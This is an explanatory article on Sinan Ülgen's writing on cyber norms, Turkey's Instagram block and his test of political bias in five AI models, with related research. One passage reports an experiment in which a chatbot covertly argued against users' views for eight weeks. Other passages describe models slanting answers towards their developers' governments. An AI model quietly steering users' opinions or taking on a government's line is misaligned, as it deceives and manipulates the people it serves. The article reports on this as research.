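# Sinan Ülgen on the geopolitics of technology and the governance of AI and cyberspace

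## Who is Sinan Ülgen, and where does the writing on technology appear?

Sinan Ülgen is a Turkish policy analyst and former diplomat who writes about foreign policy, trade and technology. He directs the Center for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies (EDAM), an independent think tank in Istanbul, and is a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His work on technology includes an eight-chapter 2016 report on rules for cyberspace, a test of how AI models answer questions about world politics, and studies of how much Europe and Turkey rely on foreign goods and cloud services. Much of it concerns the power of the few governments and companies that control technology everyone else has to use.

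### From diplomacy to think tanks

According to EDAM's *Executive and Supervisory Board*, Ülgen graduated from the University of Virginia in 1987 with a double major in computer science and economics, and earned a master's degree in European economic integration at the College of Europe in Bruges in 1990. He then joined the Turkish Foreign Service. His Carnegie Europe biography page, *Sinan Ülgen*, lists postings at the United Nations desk in Ankara (1990–1992), the Turkish Permanent Delegation to the European Union in Brussels (1992–1996) and the embassy in Tripoli (1996).

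Ülgen's years in Brussels are the most relevant to his later writing. He belonged to the team that negotiated the customs union between Turkey and the EU, which came into force at the end of 1995. It abolished tariffs on industrial goods between them and obliged Turkey to apply the EU's external tariff, on which Turkey has no vote. Thirty years later, when he wrote about Turkish data and European privacy law, Ülgen returned to much the same difficulty of a country living with rules that others write.

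After leaving diplomacy, Ülgen founded the consultancy Istanbul Economics and, in 2005, EDAM, according to the think-tank directory On Think Tanks. He wrote a book on Turkey and Europe with the economist Kemal Derviş (2004) and a handbook of EU negotiations (2005). In 2014 he served on the group of experts that NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, set up to report on transatlantic relations before that year's summit.

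Published biographies disagree about his title at EDAM. Carnegie Europe calls him chairman. EDAM names Tacan İldem, a retired ambassador and former NATO assistant secretary general, as chairman and Ülgen as director, and the Warsaw Security Forum already had İldem in the chair in a speaker profile from 2024. EDAM is the better authority on its own board, so Carnegie's entry is probably out of date. (EDAM's page has the same trouble in reverse: it still describes Ülgen as a visiting scholar at Carnegie, the post he held in 2016.)

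### Funding and interests

Microsoft supported the 2016 report *Governing Cyberspace*, and Carnegie Europe thanks the company on the copyright page. The same page carries Carnegie's standard notice that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are Ülgen's own. Publishing or funding the report therefore does not imply that Carnegie or Microsoft endorses its proposals.

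Microsoft did have a stake in the subject, though. The report covers privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows and government access to data that companies hold. Ülgen cites estimates that American companies would lose between $22 billion and $180 billion from 2013 to 2016, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance made foreign customers wary. Microsoft was then contesting a US warrant for customer emails on a server in Ireland. One of Ülgen's main recommendations, a transatlantic code of conduct for government access to online data, would have suited a company in that position. It would also have suited privacy campaigners with no money at stake, and nothing in the acknowledgement suggests that Microsoft shaped the text. Microsoft's support is worth knowing about, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal.

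Ülgen's consultancy, Istanbul Economics, gives him a potential interest in some of the policies he writes about. Carnegie describes it as a firm in public and regulatory affairs. EDAM says it advises international companies on entering the Turkish market, analyses political and economic risk, and works on regulation. Ülgen also writes on how Turkey should regulate such companies. In July 2026, he and the EDAM researcher Ulaş Akkaya published *Cloud Strategy & Data Localization*, a policy paper urging Turkey to attract foreign data-centre investment and to admit trusted international firms to its public-sector cloud, under conditions (Akkaya and Ülgen 2026). Firms hoping to sell cloud services in Turkey would welcome most of that, but would be less pleased with the demand that Turkey keep a small set of critical data at home and vet the staff who can access it. There is no evidence that a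 client influenced the argument.

EDAM relies on project funding. Its *Institutional and Legal Structure* says that it accepts project-based funding, matching grants and institutional donations. Its profile at EPIN, a Brussels-based network of think tanks, adds that it has no regular donor and no affiliation with any party, government or company. Project funding keeps an institute from depending on one donor, but it also means that readers can learn little about a particular paper's independence from a general statement and need to know who funded that paper.

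### The works on technology

Ülgen publishes long pieces mostly with Carnegie Europe and shorter arguments in newspapers and magazines. In an August 2024 op-ed in the *Financial Times*, Ülgen used a dispute between Turkey and Instagram to discuss content governance, the rules by which platforms and governments decide what may be said online. That November, Ülgen contributed to *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024), a volume by eleven authors. Economic statecraft is the use of trade, investment and industrial policy for foreign-policy ends. Encompass, a website on European affairs, also credits Ülgen as co-editor of the volume.

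Ülgen began to treat AI as a separate subject in 2025. In *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) gave five models from the United States, France and China prompts on contested foreign-policy questions. He discussed the paper's themes with the host Rym Momtaz and the Carnegie researcher Sam Winter-Levy in a podcast, *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order* (2025), which also covered the misuse of AI by hostile actors and attempts to regulate it. An article for *Foreign Policy* on political bias in AI models followed in May. The two most recent works in the table are about dependence rather than information. *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage* (Ülgen, 2026) measures the EU's exposure to foreign suppliers, and the July paper with Akkaya deals with Turkey's data.

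| Date | Title | Outlet | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Governing Cyberspace* | Carnegie Europe | Report | A joint US–EU agenda for rules on privacy, speech, data, cybercrime and cyberwar |
| 13 August 2024 | "Turkey's Instagram Spat Shows the Limits of Global Content Governance" | *Financial Times* | Op-ed | Who decides what platforms may carry |
| November 2024 | *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* | Carnegie Europe | Multi-author volume | EU economic security and foreign policy |
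| 27 January 2025 | *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | Carnegie Europe | Paper | Political leanings in the answers of five AI models |
| 16 April 2025 | *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order* | Carnegie Europe | Podcast | AI, its regulation and international politics |
| May 2025 | "Biased AI Models Are Increasing Political Polarization" | *Foreign Policy* | Op-ed | Bias in AI models and its political effects |
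| 15 June 2026 | *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage* | Carnegie Europe | Paper | Which EU imports leave it open to pressure |
| 16 July 2026 | *Cloud Strategy & Data Localization* | EDAM | Policy paper, with Ulaş Akkaya | Which data Turkey should keep at home |

Seven of these eight pieces date from August 2024 or later. Ülgen also published with Carnegie during the long gap after 2016, notably *Rewiring Globalisation* (2022). None of the eight appeared in an academic journal, so readers have to judge the methods without relying on a journal's peer review.

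Technology is also a small part of Ülgen's public work. EDAM's listings under his name, which include both his own articles and press reports that quote him, give a rough measure. From December 2024 to May 2025 there were seven items, of which one concerned AI and three concerned Syria. From October 2025 to March 2026 there were six titled items, on Iran, Gaza, Ukraine, the EU and the global order, and from April to June 2026 there was one, on nuclear power. One item in fourteen was therefore about technology. This count is too low because the listings omit the Carnegie papers of January 2025 and June 2026, but technology would still be a small share if they were included. An older Carnegie biography named cyberpolicy among his research interests. The current one names Turkish foreign policy, transatlantic relations and international trade policy, although Carnegie still associates him with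 its programme on technology and international affairs. He writes about technology as a trade and security specialist, focusing on how it affects relations between states and spending little time on engineering.

### The ideas behind the work

Cyber norms are agreed rules, binding or not, on how states and companies should behave in computer networks. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime binds the states that ratify it. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In 2016 Ülgen thought these rules were far too limited for the problems, and compared the moment to the early nuclear age, when governments had to come to terms with a technology of enormous power. He allowed that the dilemmas of cyberspace were perhaps less drastic. Writing rules for cyberspace is also different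 because private companies own most of the networks, while nuclear weapons belonged to governments.

That difference underlies the dispute between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. In a multilateral system, governments negotiate and decide, as in the UN's International Telecommunication Union. In a multistakeholder system, companies, engineers and civil-society groups take part alongside governments. The standard example is ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names, which the US government released from its contractual oversight in 2016. Russia and China have generally pressed for more government authority, while the United States and the EU have defended the multistakeholder model. When Ülgen calls for "multilateral norms", he means norms that many countries share, so the phrase does not by itself put him on the Russian and Chinese side.

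A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to prompts. During training, the system adjusts billions of internal numbers until it can predict well how a passage continues. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings they choose, which turns it into an assistant and affects how it handles contested subjects. Ülgen attributes models' leanings mainly to the text they learn from. He argues that writing from one society carries that society's assumptions, that English is far better represented than most languages, and that models' output becomes part of the material that people and later models learn from. This explanation is sound but incomplete, because two models trained on much the same text can still answer a question about Taiwan differently if their developers tuned them differently. An answer alone is therefore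 not enough to identify the source of a slant.

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to make its own choices about technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The EU adopted the term for its Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026. Orange Wang reported on the package in the *South China Morning Post* and included a Chinese academic's view that the aim may prove an illusion while the United States and China dominate AI. Chatham House, the London institute, also considers complete independence in AI out of reach for middle powers and looks for partial forms of control. In practice, the term covers a range of positions between full self-sufficiency and full reliance.

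Akkaya and Ülgen make the idea more precise for data by distinguishing three terms. Data localization is a legal duty to store and process certain data inside the country. Data residency is a company's own choice of where to keep its data. Data sovereignty concerns which legal authorities can reach the data, the company that runs the system, its staff or the encryption keys. A hospital's records may sit on a server in Ankara, but if the company running the server has a foreign parent, a court in the parent's country may still be able to demand them. A "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service designed to limit that kind of foreign legal and operational control. The distinction is probably the 2026 paper's most useful conceptual contribution, since a law that only fixes the location of servers can be expensive and still leave foreign control in place.

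The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the last idea, weaponized interdependence, in a 2019 article of that name. It contrasts with the long-held liberal view that countries which depend on one another through trade have less reason to fight. Newman, writing in the American Academy in Berlin's *Continental Divide*, points out that many of globalization's networks have become centralized around a few key firms. A state with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They give examples of both from SWIFT, the international bank messaging network. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 Iranian banks lost access to the network under Western pressure. For years Europeans could regard this mainly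 as a tool that worked in their favour, but in 2025 Bruegel, the Brussels economics institute, argued that American use of it might now work against European interests.

In the 2026 paper on EU trade, Ülgen borrows the term and applies it more broadly, to the deliberate use of supply chains as instruments of statecraft. Farrell and Newman examine the shape of a network and who controls its hub, while Ülgen examines imported goods by how few countries supply each one, how hard it would be to replace and how far the supplier's politics are from Europe's. His version suits batteries and solar cells, where the danger is that a dominant exporter stops shipping. It is less useful for assessing dependence on payment networks, cloud services or chip-design software, because these barely appear in statistics on trade in goods.

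## What rules does Ülgen propose for cyberspace and online speech?

Ülgen's fullest set of proposals is in *Governing Cyberspace*, which Carnegie Europe published on 18 January 2016. He wanted the United States and the European Union to write rules together, on subjects including espionage and the taxation of online sales, and then win over other countries. One chapter covers online speech. He returned to that subject in 2024, after Turkey had blocked Instagram for nine days. By then he had largely given up on a global agreement between governments and looked to the platforms instead.

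### Why the United States and Europe should go first

In the report, Ülgen argues that technology has advanced faster than policy. He thinks this gap is harder to manage than it was with nuclear weapons, because cyberweapons face no comparable barriers to their spread. He writes that only two countries had nuclear weapons ten years after their first use. There were three, since Britain tested a bomb in 1952, but his comparison still holds, because by 2016 many governments and private groups could already attack computer networks.

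Ülgen thinks the United States and Europe should lead because of their economic and technological weight. He gives two precedents in his commentary *Cyberspace and the World Order* (2016). Western countries set up the postwar trading system, and European governments led on climate rules, which succeeded only after Washington backed them.

The United States and the European Union disagreed about much of cyberpolicy. American law puts free speech ahead of privacy once information is public, while European courts give the two almost equal weight. Edward Snowden's disclosures had also made European governments distrust American promises about data. Ülgen proposes starting where Washington and Brussels already agree, or nearly agree, and building global rules from there. He doesn't try to settle their disputes, and he dismisses a binding global standard on privacy and security as unrealistic.

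In *Better rule making for cyberspace will require bridging the transatlantic divide*, Ülgen (2016) expected that the way to extend a joint position to other countries would vary by subject. Taxing online sales would need global rules from the start, probably through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Cybersecurity rules would grow out of bilateral agreements, such as the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised restraint towards each other's networks, including on economic espionage. The G20 adopted a similar commitment that November.

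The example is good, but it doesn't support his main thesis very well. The United States and China produced the most promising new rule in his account without Europe. Ülgen still ends the article, published in E!Sharp on 9 June, by pleading for transatlantic partnership and blaming American surveillance for the lack of it.

### The five recommendations

Ülgen first recommends that American and European governments adopt a joint code of conduct for their access to data that companies hold. They would standardize their requests for user data and content removal, and promise not to make companies build backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let officials into encrypted systems. He thought recent court decisions made this easier. The EU's top court had rejected mandatory data retention in 2014, and a New York appeals court had found the bulk collection of American phone records illegal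 in 2015.

Ülgen proposes a new multilateral instrument on cybercrime. In 2011, China, Russia and two Central Asian states submitted a code of conduct for information security to the UN, but Western governments opposed it as a licence for censorship. Ülgen suggests that they try something narrower, focused on prevention. He sees helping countries detect attacks and trace their source as a promising place to start.

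Two more recommendations concern trade. Companies that lose secrets to foreign hackers have no remedy under trade law, so Ülgen wants the WTO to recognize a penalty against the firms that benefit from the theft. He also wants common norms for exporting surveillance technology. Repressive governments need the latest equipment to monitor and censor their citizens, and exporters could agree not to supply it.

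Finally, Ülgen recommends a stronger NATO mandate for cyberdeterrence. NATO had confined itself to defence, partly because the United States would not discuss its offensive capabilities even with allies. Ülgen argues that this secrecy makes opponents more likely to miscalculate, and that NATO should plan for offensive operations as well. Only a few allies had offensive cyberweapons, so the alliance would need rules for sharing them, as it has for nuclear weapons.

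The chapter on cyberwar also contains good reasons to doubt this proposal. Ülgen explains that governments struggle to identify an attacker, and that a cyberweapon can copy itself and spread to civilian systems in ways its users can't predict. A threat to retaliate is less credible if the victim may not know who attacked or how much damage its response will do. He treats both problems as reasons for new rules but doesn't consider how much they weaken deterrence.

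### How he scored the options

Ülgen closes the report with a table that rates 18 policies from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how likely the United States and the EU are to converge on them and how large the global impact would be if they did. Eight policies score at least 2 on both measures.

| Policy | Likelihood of US–EU convergence | Global impact | Headline recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms for exporting surveillance technology | 3 | 3 | Yes |
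| Universal membership of the Budapest Convention | 3 | 3 | No |
| Norms for government access to company data | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| New instrument to prevent cybercrime | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Stronger NATO cyberdeterrence | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Trade penalties for economic cyberespionage | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| More sharing of online data between governments | 3 | 2 | No |
| Larger Freedom Online Coalition | 3 | 2 | No |

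The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, gets top marks but is oddly not among the five. Ülgen probably left it out because the US and the EU were already promoting it. The EU, for instance, tied its cybersecurity aid to acceptance of the treaty. He may have left out the Freedom Online Coalition for the same reason, since this group of 29 governments already existed to defend rights online.

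The other ten policies score 1 on at least one measure. Six score 3 for likelihood and 1 for impact, so they would be easy to agree on but make little difference. Two score 1 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so they would make a large difference but are unlikely to be agreed on. One of these is freeing cross-border data flows through the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade deal that the United States and the European Union were then negotiating. Limits on zero-day exploits, which are attacks through software flaws that the developer doesn't yet know about, score 1 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Ülgen wanted to outlaw their sale and restrict their use by governments, but intelligence agencies were among the buyers.

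The source line under the table reads "Author's evaluation", and Ülgen gives no criteria for the numbers. His ratings for whole subjects also don't follow from the ratings of the policies under them. Internet governance gets 2 for impact, although both of its policies get 1.

A high likelihood score also doesn't indicate whether a rule would pass. Ülgen gives trade penalties for espionage a 3, yet he acknowledges that changing WTO rules requires the consent of every member, including China. Even American agreement looks doubtful, because he writes that Washington doesn't deny spying for economic advantage. The scores are an experienced negotiator's guesses, more useful for understanding his priorities than for forecasting.

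### A reply from Moscow

The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, published a response by Elena Zinovieva, a political scientist at MGIMO University. She agrees that cyberspace needs international rules and accepts the comparison with nuclear arms control. She objects mainly to the idea of leadership, arguing that if one side tries to strengthen its lead, others must lose and compromise gets harder. She would treat cyberspace as a shared resource, like outer space, and build on the work of the UN's group of government experts. She also calls the plan for closer US–EU ties fragile because the United States had spied on its allies.

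The point about surveillance is right, though Ülgen makes it himself. The objection to leadership is too sweeping, since two governments can draft a rule that others later find useful, and Ülgen also recommends direct talks with Russia and China on limits to cyberconflict. But the objection does hold for two of his proposals, a more offensive NATO and a ban on selling surveillance equipment to "illiberal regimes". Both are aimed at Russia and China, whose governments had little reason to see them as common rules.

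Zinovieva's alternative also has a problem, because its rules could reach political speech. She explains that Russia prefers the term "information space", which covers information itself as well as computer networks, and that Moscow's position is a response to the Arab Spring. This is the underlying disagreement between the two authors, and a neutral venue at the UN wouldn't resolve it.

### What happened to the proposals

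A new treaty on cybercrime did follow, but Russia initiated it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not signed. Only three countries have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

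Ülgen was right that a broader instrument than the Budapest Convention was possible, but wrong about where the initiative would come from. His middling score of 2 for transatlantic convergence looks fair. Russia got only part of what it wanted from the new UN treaty. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Moscow wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty on hacking and fraud, which it plans to ratify with reservations. The Budapest Convention has meanwhile grown from the 47 ratifications Ülgen counted to 84 parties.

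The TTIP trade talks failed. The Dutch government's *What is the current situation with regard to the TTIP?* lists fifteen rounds, the last in October 2016. In April 2019 the EU's Council declared the negotiating mandate "obsolete and no longer relevant", in a statement quoted by the International Trade Compliance Update. Ülgen had given agreement on data flows through TTIP the lowest score for likelihood, so the collapse bears out his caution. It also removed the forum where he had hoped to see a transatlantic standard on data.

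His proposal on company data has had more success. In December 2022 the EU and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by private companies. Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023) lists its seven principles: a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, careful data handling, transparency, oversight and redress. The declaration covers policing and also national security, which had been the hardest part of the dispute after Snowden. But it isn't binding, it mostly records safeguards that members already had, and none of its principles rules out demands for backdoors.

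Work on wider cyber norms has stayed at the UN, as Zinovieva wanted. A new Global Mechanism on the security of information technology held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists sessions on threats, voluntary norms, international law and capacity building. At the meeting, several governments complained that others had blocked outside organizations from attending.

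The split between multilateral and multistakeholder governance that Ülgen described ten years ago still divides governments, including in talks on the UN cybercrime convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that states failed in January 2026 to agree on the convention's rules of procedure, mainly because of the articles on non-governmental participants.

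### The Instagram block and the limits of global rules

Turkey blocked Instagram on 2 August 2024, two days after the killing of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran. A senior Turkish official had accused the platform of censoring condolence messages. The communications authority gave no reason on its website, but one of its officials told Turkish media that the problem was "criminal content", according to Fortune's *Instagram blocked by Turkish government over its censorship of eulogies* (2024). Turkey restored access on 10 August after talks with Instagram's owner, Meta.

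Ülgen (2024), in *Turkey's Instagram spat shows the limits of global content governance*, calls Turkey's block on Instagram heavy-handed and disproportionate, and traces it to a disagreement over Hamas. Many Western governments regard Hamas as a terrorist organization, and a platform that leaves up praise for it could face liability in Western courts. President Erdoğan regards Hamas as a liberation movement, so he sees removing that praise as censorship. Ülgen thinks many countries outside the West share the broader complaint that platforms apply a Western view of politics to everyone.

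Ülgen writes that an international regime should, in principle, set the limits of online speech, which would also give platforms predictable rules. But he believes global politics would defeat any such attempt, and that the most one can expect is agreement among like-minded countries. He therefore asks platforms to revise their own policies, become more transparent, accountable and representative, and show that they are making a real effort to include a wider range of viewpoints.

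Ülgen says that earlier rulings by Turkey's Constitutional Court were "undoubtedly" a major reason why the Instagram block was short, but bargaining with Meta explains the end of the block at least as well. Global Voices' *Turkey blocks access to Instagram* (2024) reports that the minister responsible said the ban would end once Instagram complied. Haylamaz's *Instagram Banned* (2024) adds that the court had struck down one article of the internet law and left other blocking powers unexamined. Turkey restricted social media again in March 2025, during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, and OSW's *Discipline and punish* (2025) finds that the law allowed it.

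Ülgen's example of agreement among like-minded countries is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services and shutting out rivals. It has almost nothing to do with what people may say. Ülgen writes "digital norms", so the example isn't strictly an error, but it doesn't help an argument about speech. The Digital Services Act would have fitted better, since it governs how platforms handle illegal content and explain their decisions. Even that law largely leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national legislation. The EU's members could agree on procedure much more easily than on a common limit to speech, which supports Ülgen's pessimism better than the Digital Markets Act does.

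Ülgen's closing proposal is easiest to defend on transparency. Meta removes praise for people and groups on its list of dangerous organizations, and SMEX's *Why did Türkiye ban Instagram for nine days?* points out that the list isn't public. Publishing it would at least let users in Turkey see which rule they had broken. The proposal is harder to defend on representativeness. Ülgen doesn't say who should represent whom, or what a platform should do when the Turkish government and Turkish users want different things. And if Meta removes tributes to Haniyeh partly because Western courts might hold it liable, as he suggests, consulting more people outside the West won't change the result.

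In 2016, by contrast, Ülgen thought that international human rights law already protected online speech and that the problem was governments violating it. He complained that companies were making decisions normally reserved for courts, under vague and inconsistent standards. He also noted that American platforms applied American ideas about free speech in countries that didn't share them, but he still hoped that the United States and the EU could promote online freedom together.

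By 2024 he no longer treated the Western position as the natural starting point for global rules. The change partly reflects the different subject, since governments can agree on how to investigate fraud without agreeing about Hamas. In practice, companies would keep the power over speech that worried him in 2016, but he asks them to use it more openly and with more kinds of people in mind.

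## What did Ülgen's test of five AI models find, and what policy follows?

Ülgen, who is concerned about Western bias on platforms, has also examined bias in AI. In *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, he put ten prompts about world politics to five large language models. He concluded that the models have different worldviews, that the language of a prompt can change the answer, and that some models answer like a government spokesperson. The differences he found are real, but his test is too small to show how stable they are, and later research casts doubt on his explanation of them.

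### How the test worked

Two of the models were American (OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B), one was French (Mistral 7B) and two were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen and Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance). Nine of the prompts were statements for the model to accept or reject, such as that NATO is a threat to Russia or that Hamas isn't a terrorist entity. The tenth was a question about whether promoting democracy abroad should be a foreign policy goal. Ülgen told the models to take a firm position so that they wouldn't just list arguments on both sides.

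He tested all five models in English and repeated the exercise in Chinese only with Qwen. He saw no need to do so with Doubao, because its English answers already followed Beijing's official views closely. He then compared the answers and matched each model to a school of thought in international relations.

| Model | Ülgen's label | Are Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement valid? | Curb exports of advanced AI chips to China? | Was NATO's Kosovo intervention lawful? | Should the US fight for Taiwan if necessary? |
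|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Liberal internationalist | Yes | Yes | Not fully | No |
| Llama 3 70B | Realist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral 7B | Liberal and constructivist | To some extent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, in English | Liberal internationalist | Not entirely | With caution, no blanket curb | Not fully | As a last resort |
| Qwen, in Chinese | Closer to Beijing | Yes | No | – | No |
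| Doubao | Chinese nationalist | Yes | No | No | No |

The answers on chip exports divided by country. ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral all favoured curbs. ChatGPT's reasons included American national security and economic leadership, while Mistral's also mentioned Europe's technological position. Doubao opposed any restriction as a breach of free trade and predicted that curbs would speed up China's own research. Qwen took a middle position in English but opposed restrictions outright in Chinese.

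The answers on NATO enlargement divide less clearly along national lines. Qwen's English answer mostly rejected Russia's concerns, on the ground that sovereign states may choose their own alliances. Its Chinese answer called the concerns reasonable and cited past invasions of Russia from the west. Ülgen treats this as a move towards Beijing's worldview. But ChatGPT and Llama also accepted Russia's concerns, so Qwen's Chinese answer was closer to the American models' answers than its English one was. The reasons a model gave here reveal more about its national leaning than whether it accepted the concerns. Only Doubao's answer, for example, accused NATO of treacherously breaking a promise not to expand.

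### The three findings

Ülgen's main finding is that the choice of model matters, because each one brings different assumptions to the same event.

He also finds that the language used can affect a model's answers. He reports that Qwen's answers shifted in Chinese on NATO enlargement, globalization, chips, Taiwan and human rights, but were nearly the same in both languages on democracy promotion.

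Ülgen also found what he calls identification bias, where a model answers as though it represented a government. Llama supported promoting democracy abroad partly because this fits American values, although the prompt didn't mention the United States. Doubao often repeated official Chinese positions. Llama answered from an American perspective only some of the time, and Ülgen considers this inconsistency a problem too, since users can't predict which kind of answer they will get. He exempts ChatGPT from this criticism, which is generous given that it appealed to US national security in its answer on chips.

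### Do the labels fit?

Ülgen calls Llama a realist with a muscular American outlook, but its answers mostly don't fit that label. Realists hold that states pursue power and security, and they tend to be sceptical of wars fought for law or values. Llama condemned the Kosovo intervention more firmly than ChatGPT did, citing the lack of UN authorization and the damage to international institutions. It also opposed a war over Taiwan. A realist could oppose both wars, but would be unlikely to base the objection to Kosovo on international law, or to support promoting democracy abroad, as Llama did.

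Mistral's answers favored force the most. They were the only ones to describe the Kosovo intervention as lawful and the most supportive of the United States fighting for Taiwan. The label "muscular" would fit Mistral better than it fits Llama. The constructivist label is harder to make sense of, because constructivism is a theory about how shared ideas and identities shape what states want, and it doesn't imply a position on whether to defend Taiwan.

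Doubao's label fits best, though even Doubao answered that democracy and human rights are universal values. It added that each country should find its own path to them.

Ülgen also states that none of the models based its answers on false information, which is doubtful. Mistral's answers cited the UN's definition of terrorism, but UN members have never agreed on a general one. They also justified the Kosovo intervention as collective defence, although Yugoslavia hadn't attacked a NATO member.

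### Weaknesses in the method

Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ülgen doesn't report repeating any prompt, so some of the gap between Qwen's English and Chinese answers could be chance. He recommends that later studies test consistency more carefully. He also had no scoring scheme and doesn't mention a second reader, so a description such as "balanced" is his own judgement.

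Ten prompts is a small sample, especially since two concern Russia and NATO and two concern Hamas. Ülgen also told the models to take a firm stance, which most users never do. Mistral 7B has about a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Llama 3 70B, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about a European worldview. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, and the findings may not apply to those.

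Ülgen later described the results more firmly than the paper does. In the April 2025 podcast with Momtaz and colleagues, he said he had used two Chinese models and that asking in Chinese gives a "totally different answer". In the paper, this happened only with Qwen, and not on every prompt. He also recalled Llama answering on behalf of the US government on a question about NATO, but the paper's clearest example of this concerns democracy promotion.

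### What larger studies found

Another study supports Ülgen's basic claim that models take sides. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' views of it. It avoided two problems with Ülgen's test by running each scenario three times and letting models answer that both views were equally correct or that both were misleading, and it still found clear political bias.

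His explanation has held up less well. Ülgen suggests that Qwen probably drew on English text for its English answers and Chinese text for its Chinese ones, and that the answers reflected the worldview of that text, but he didn't test this. He partly bases his case for the role of training data on ChatGPT's statement that its data may influence its biases. This is weak evidence because a model's account of its own training is unreliable.

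Bladon and Bent (2026) did test it in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared seven models from American, French and Chinese developers before (base model) and after (chat model) the developer's further training. Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that a preference for whichever side was defending itself wouldn't look like national bias.

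Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen's base model had no significant preference on China, but its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, further training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country. If that result holds, the developer's choices affect a model's preferences more than the text used to train the base model, and Ülgen misidentified the main source of the bias.

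The pattern may not hold everywhere. Six out of seven could be luck, and Yi, a Chinese model, moved the other way. Bladon and Bent used small models, and they acknowledge that a base model might have leanings that their multiple-choice test misses. They also can't tell whether developers intended the shift or caused it accidentally while training for something else. When Qwen could explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference for China fell to roughly 2 to 1, so the size of the bias depends heavily on how the question is asked.

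Their results on language also complicate Ülgen's. Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, which isn't enough to rule out chance. Qwen became less favourable, falling from 18:1 to about 7:1. Bladon and Bent suggest that its English score was already at its maximum, but that would explain a lack of increase better than a fall. Their scenarios leave out Taiwan and semiconductor policy, where Ülgen saw Qwen shift, so both results can be right. Still, his paper doesn't show that asking in Chinese generally brings out Beijing's view.

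In *PowerBench*, a more practical test, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, varying the nationality of the user and the target. They found no pattern of models favouring their developers' countries, although they had expected one. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. The effect was small, with refusal rates in the main comparison of the American and Chinese sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

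The language of the request changed individual models' refusal rates a great deal, but in different directions, so the effects largely cancelled out on average. This supports Ülgen's general point that language matters, but not a rule about which political leaning each language produces.

### Do slanted answers change people's views?

Ülgen writes that students who ask models about world events will "inevitably be conditioned" by the answers. His test can't show this because it measured what models wrote, not what readers came to believe.

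The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a political statement, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points. Its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

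Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

But these systems had instructions to persuade, while Ülgen worries about a slant in ordinary answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

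"Inevitably" is therefore too strong. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its participants already held a view. A student who knows nothing about Kosovo and asks whether the intervention was lawful may well be easier to influence, having no earlier opinion to defend and having chosen to raise the subject. Small shifts could also add up if most people relied on models that leaned the same way, whereas models with opposing slants would partly offset one another.

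### The remedies

Ülgen wants developers to be more open about how they train models and what data they use. This is sensible, but if Bladon and Bent are right, the later training matters most, so developers would need to disclose how they carry it out as well as list their data sets. Ülgen's recommendation allows for this, since he admits that the cause of the differences is unknown.

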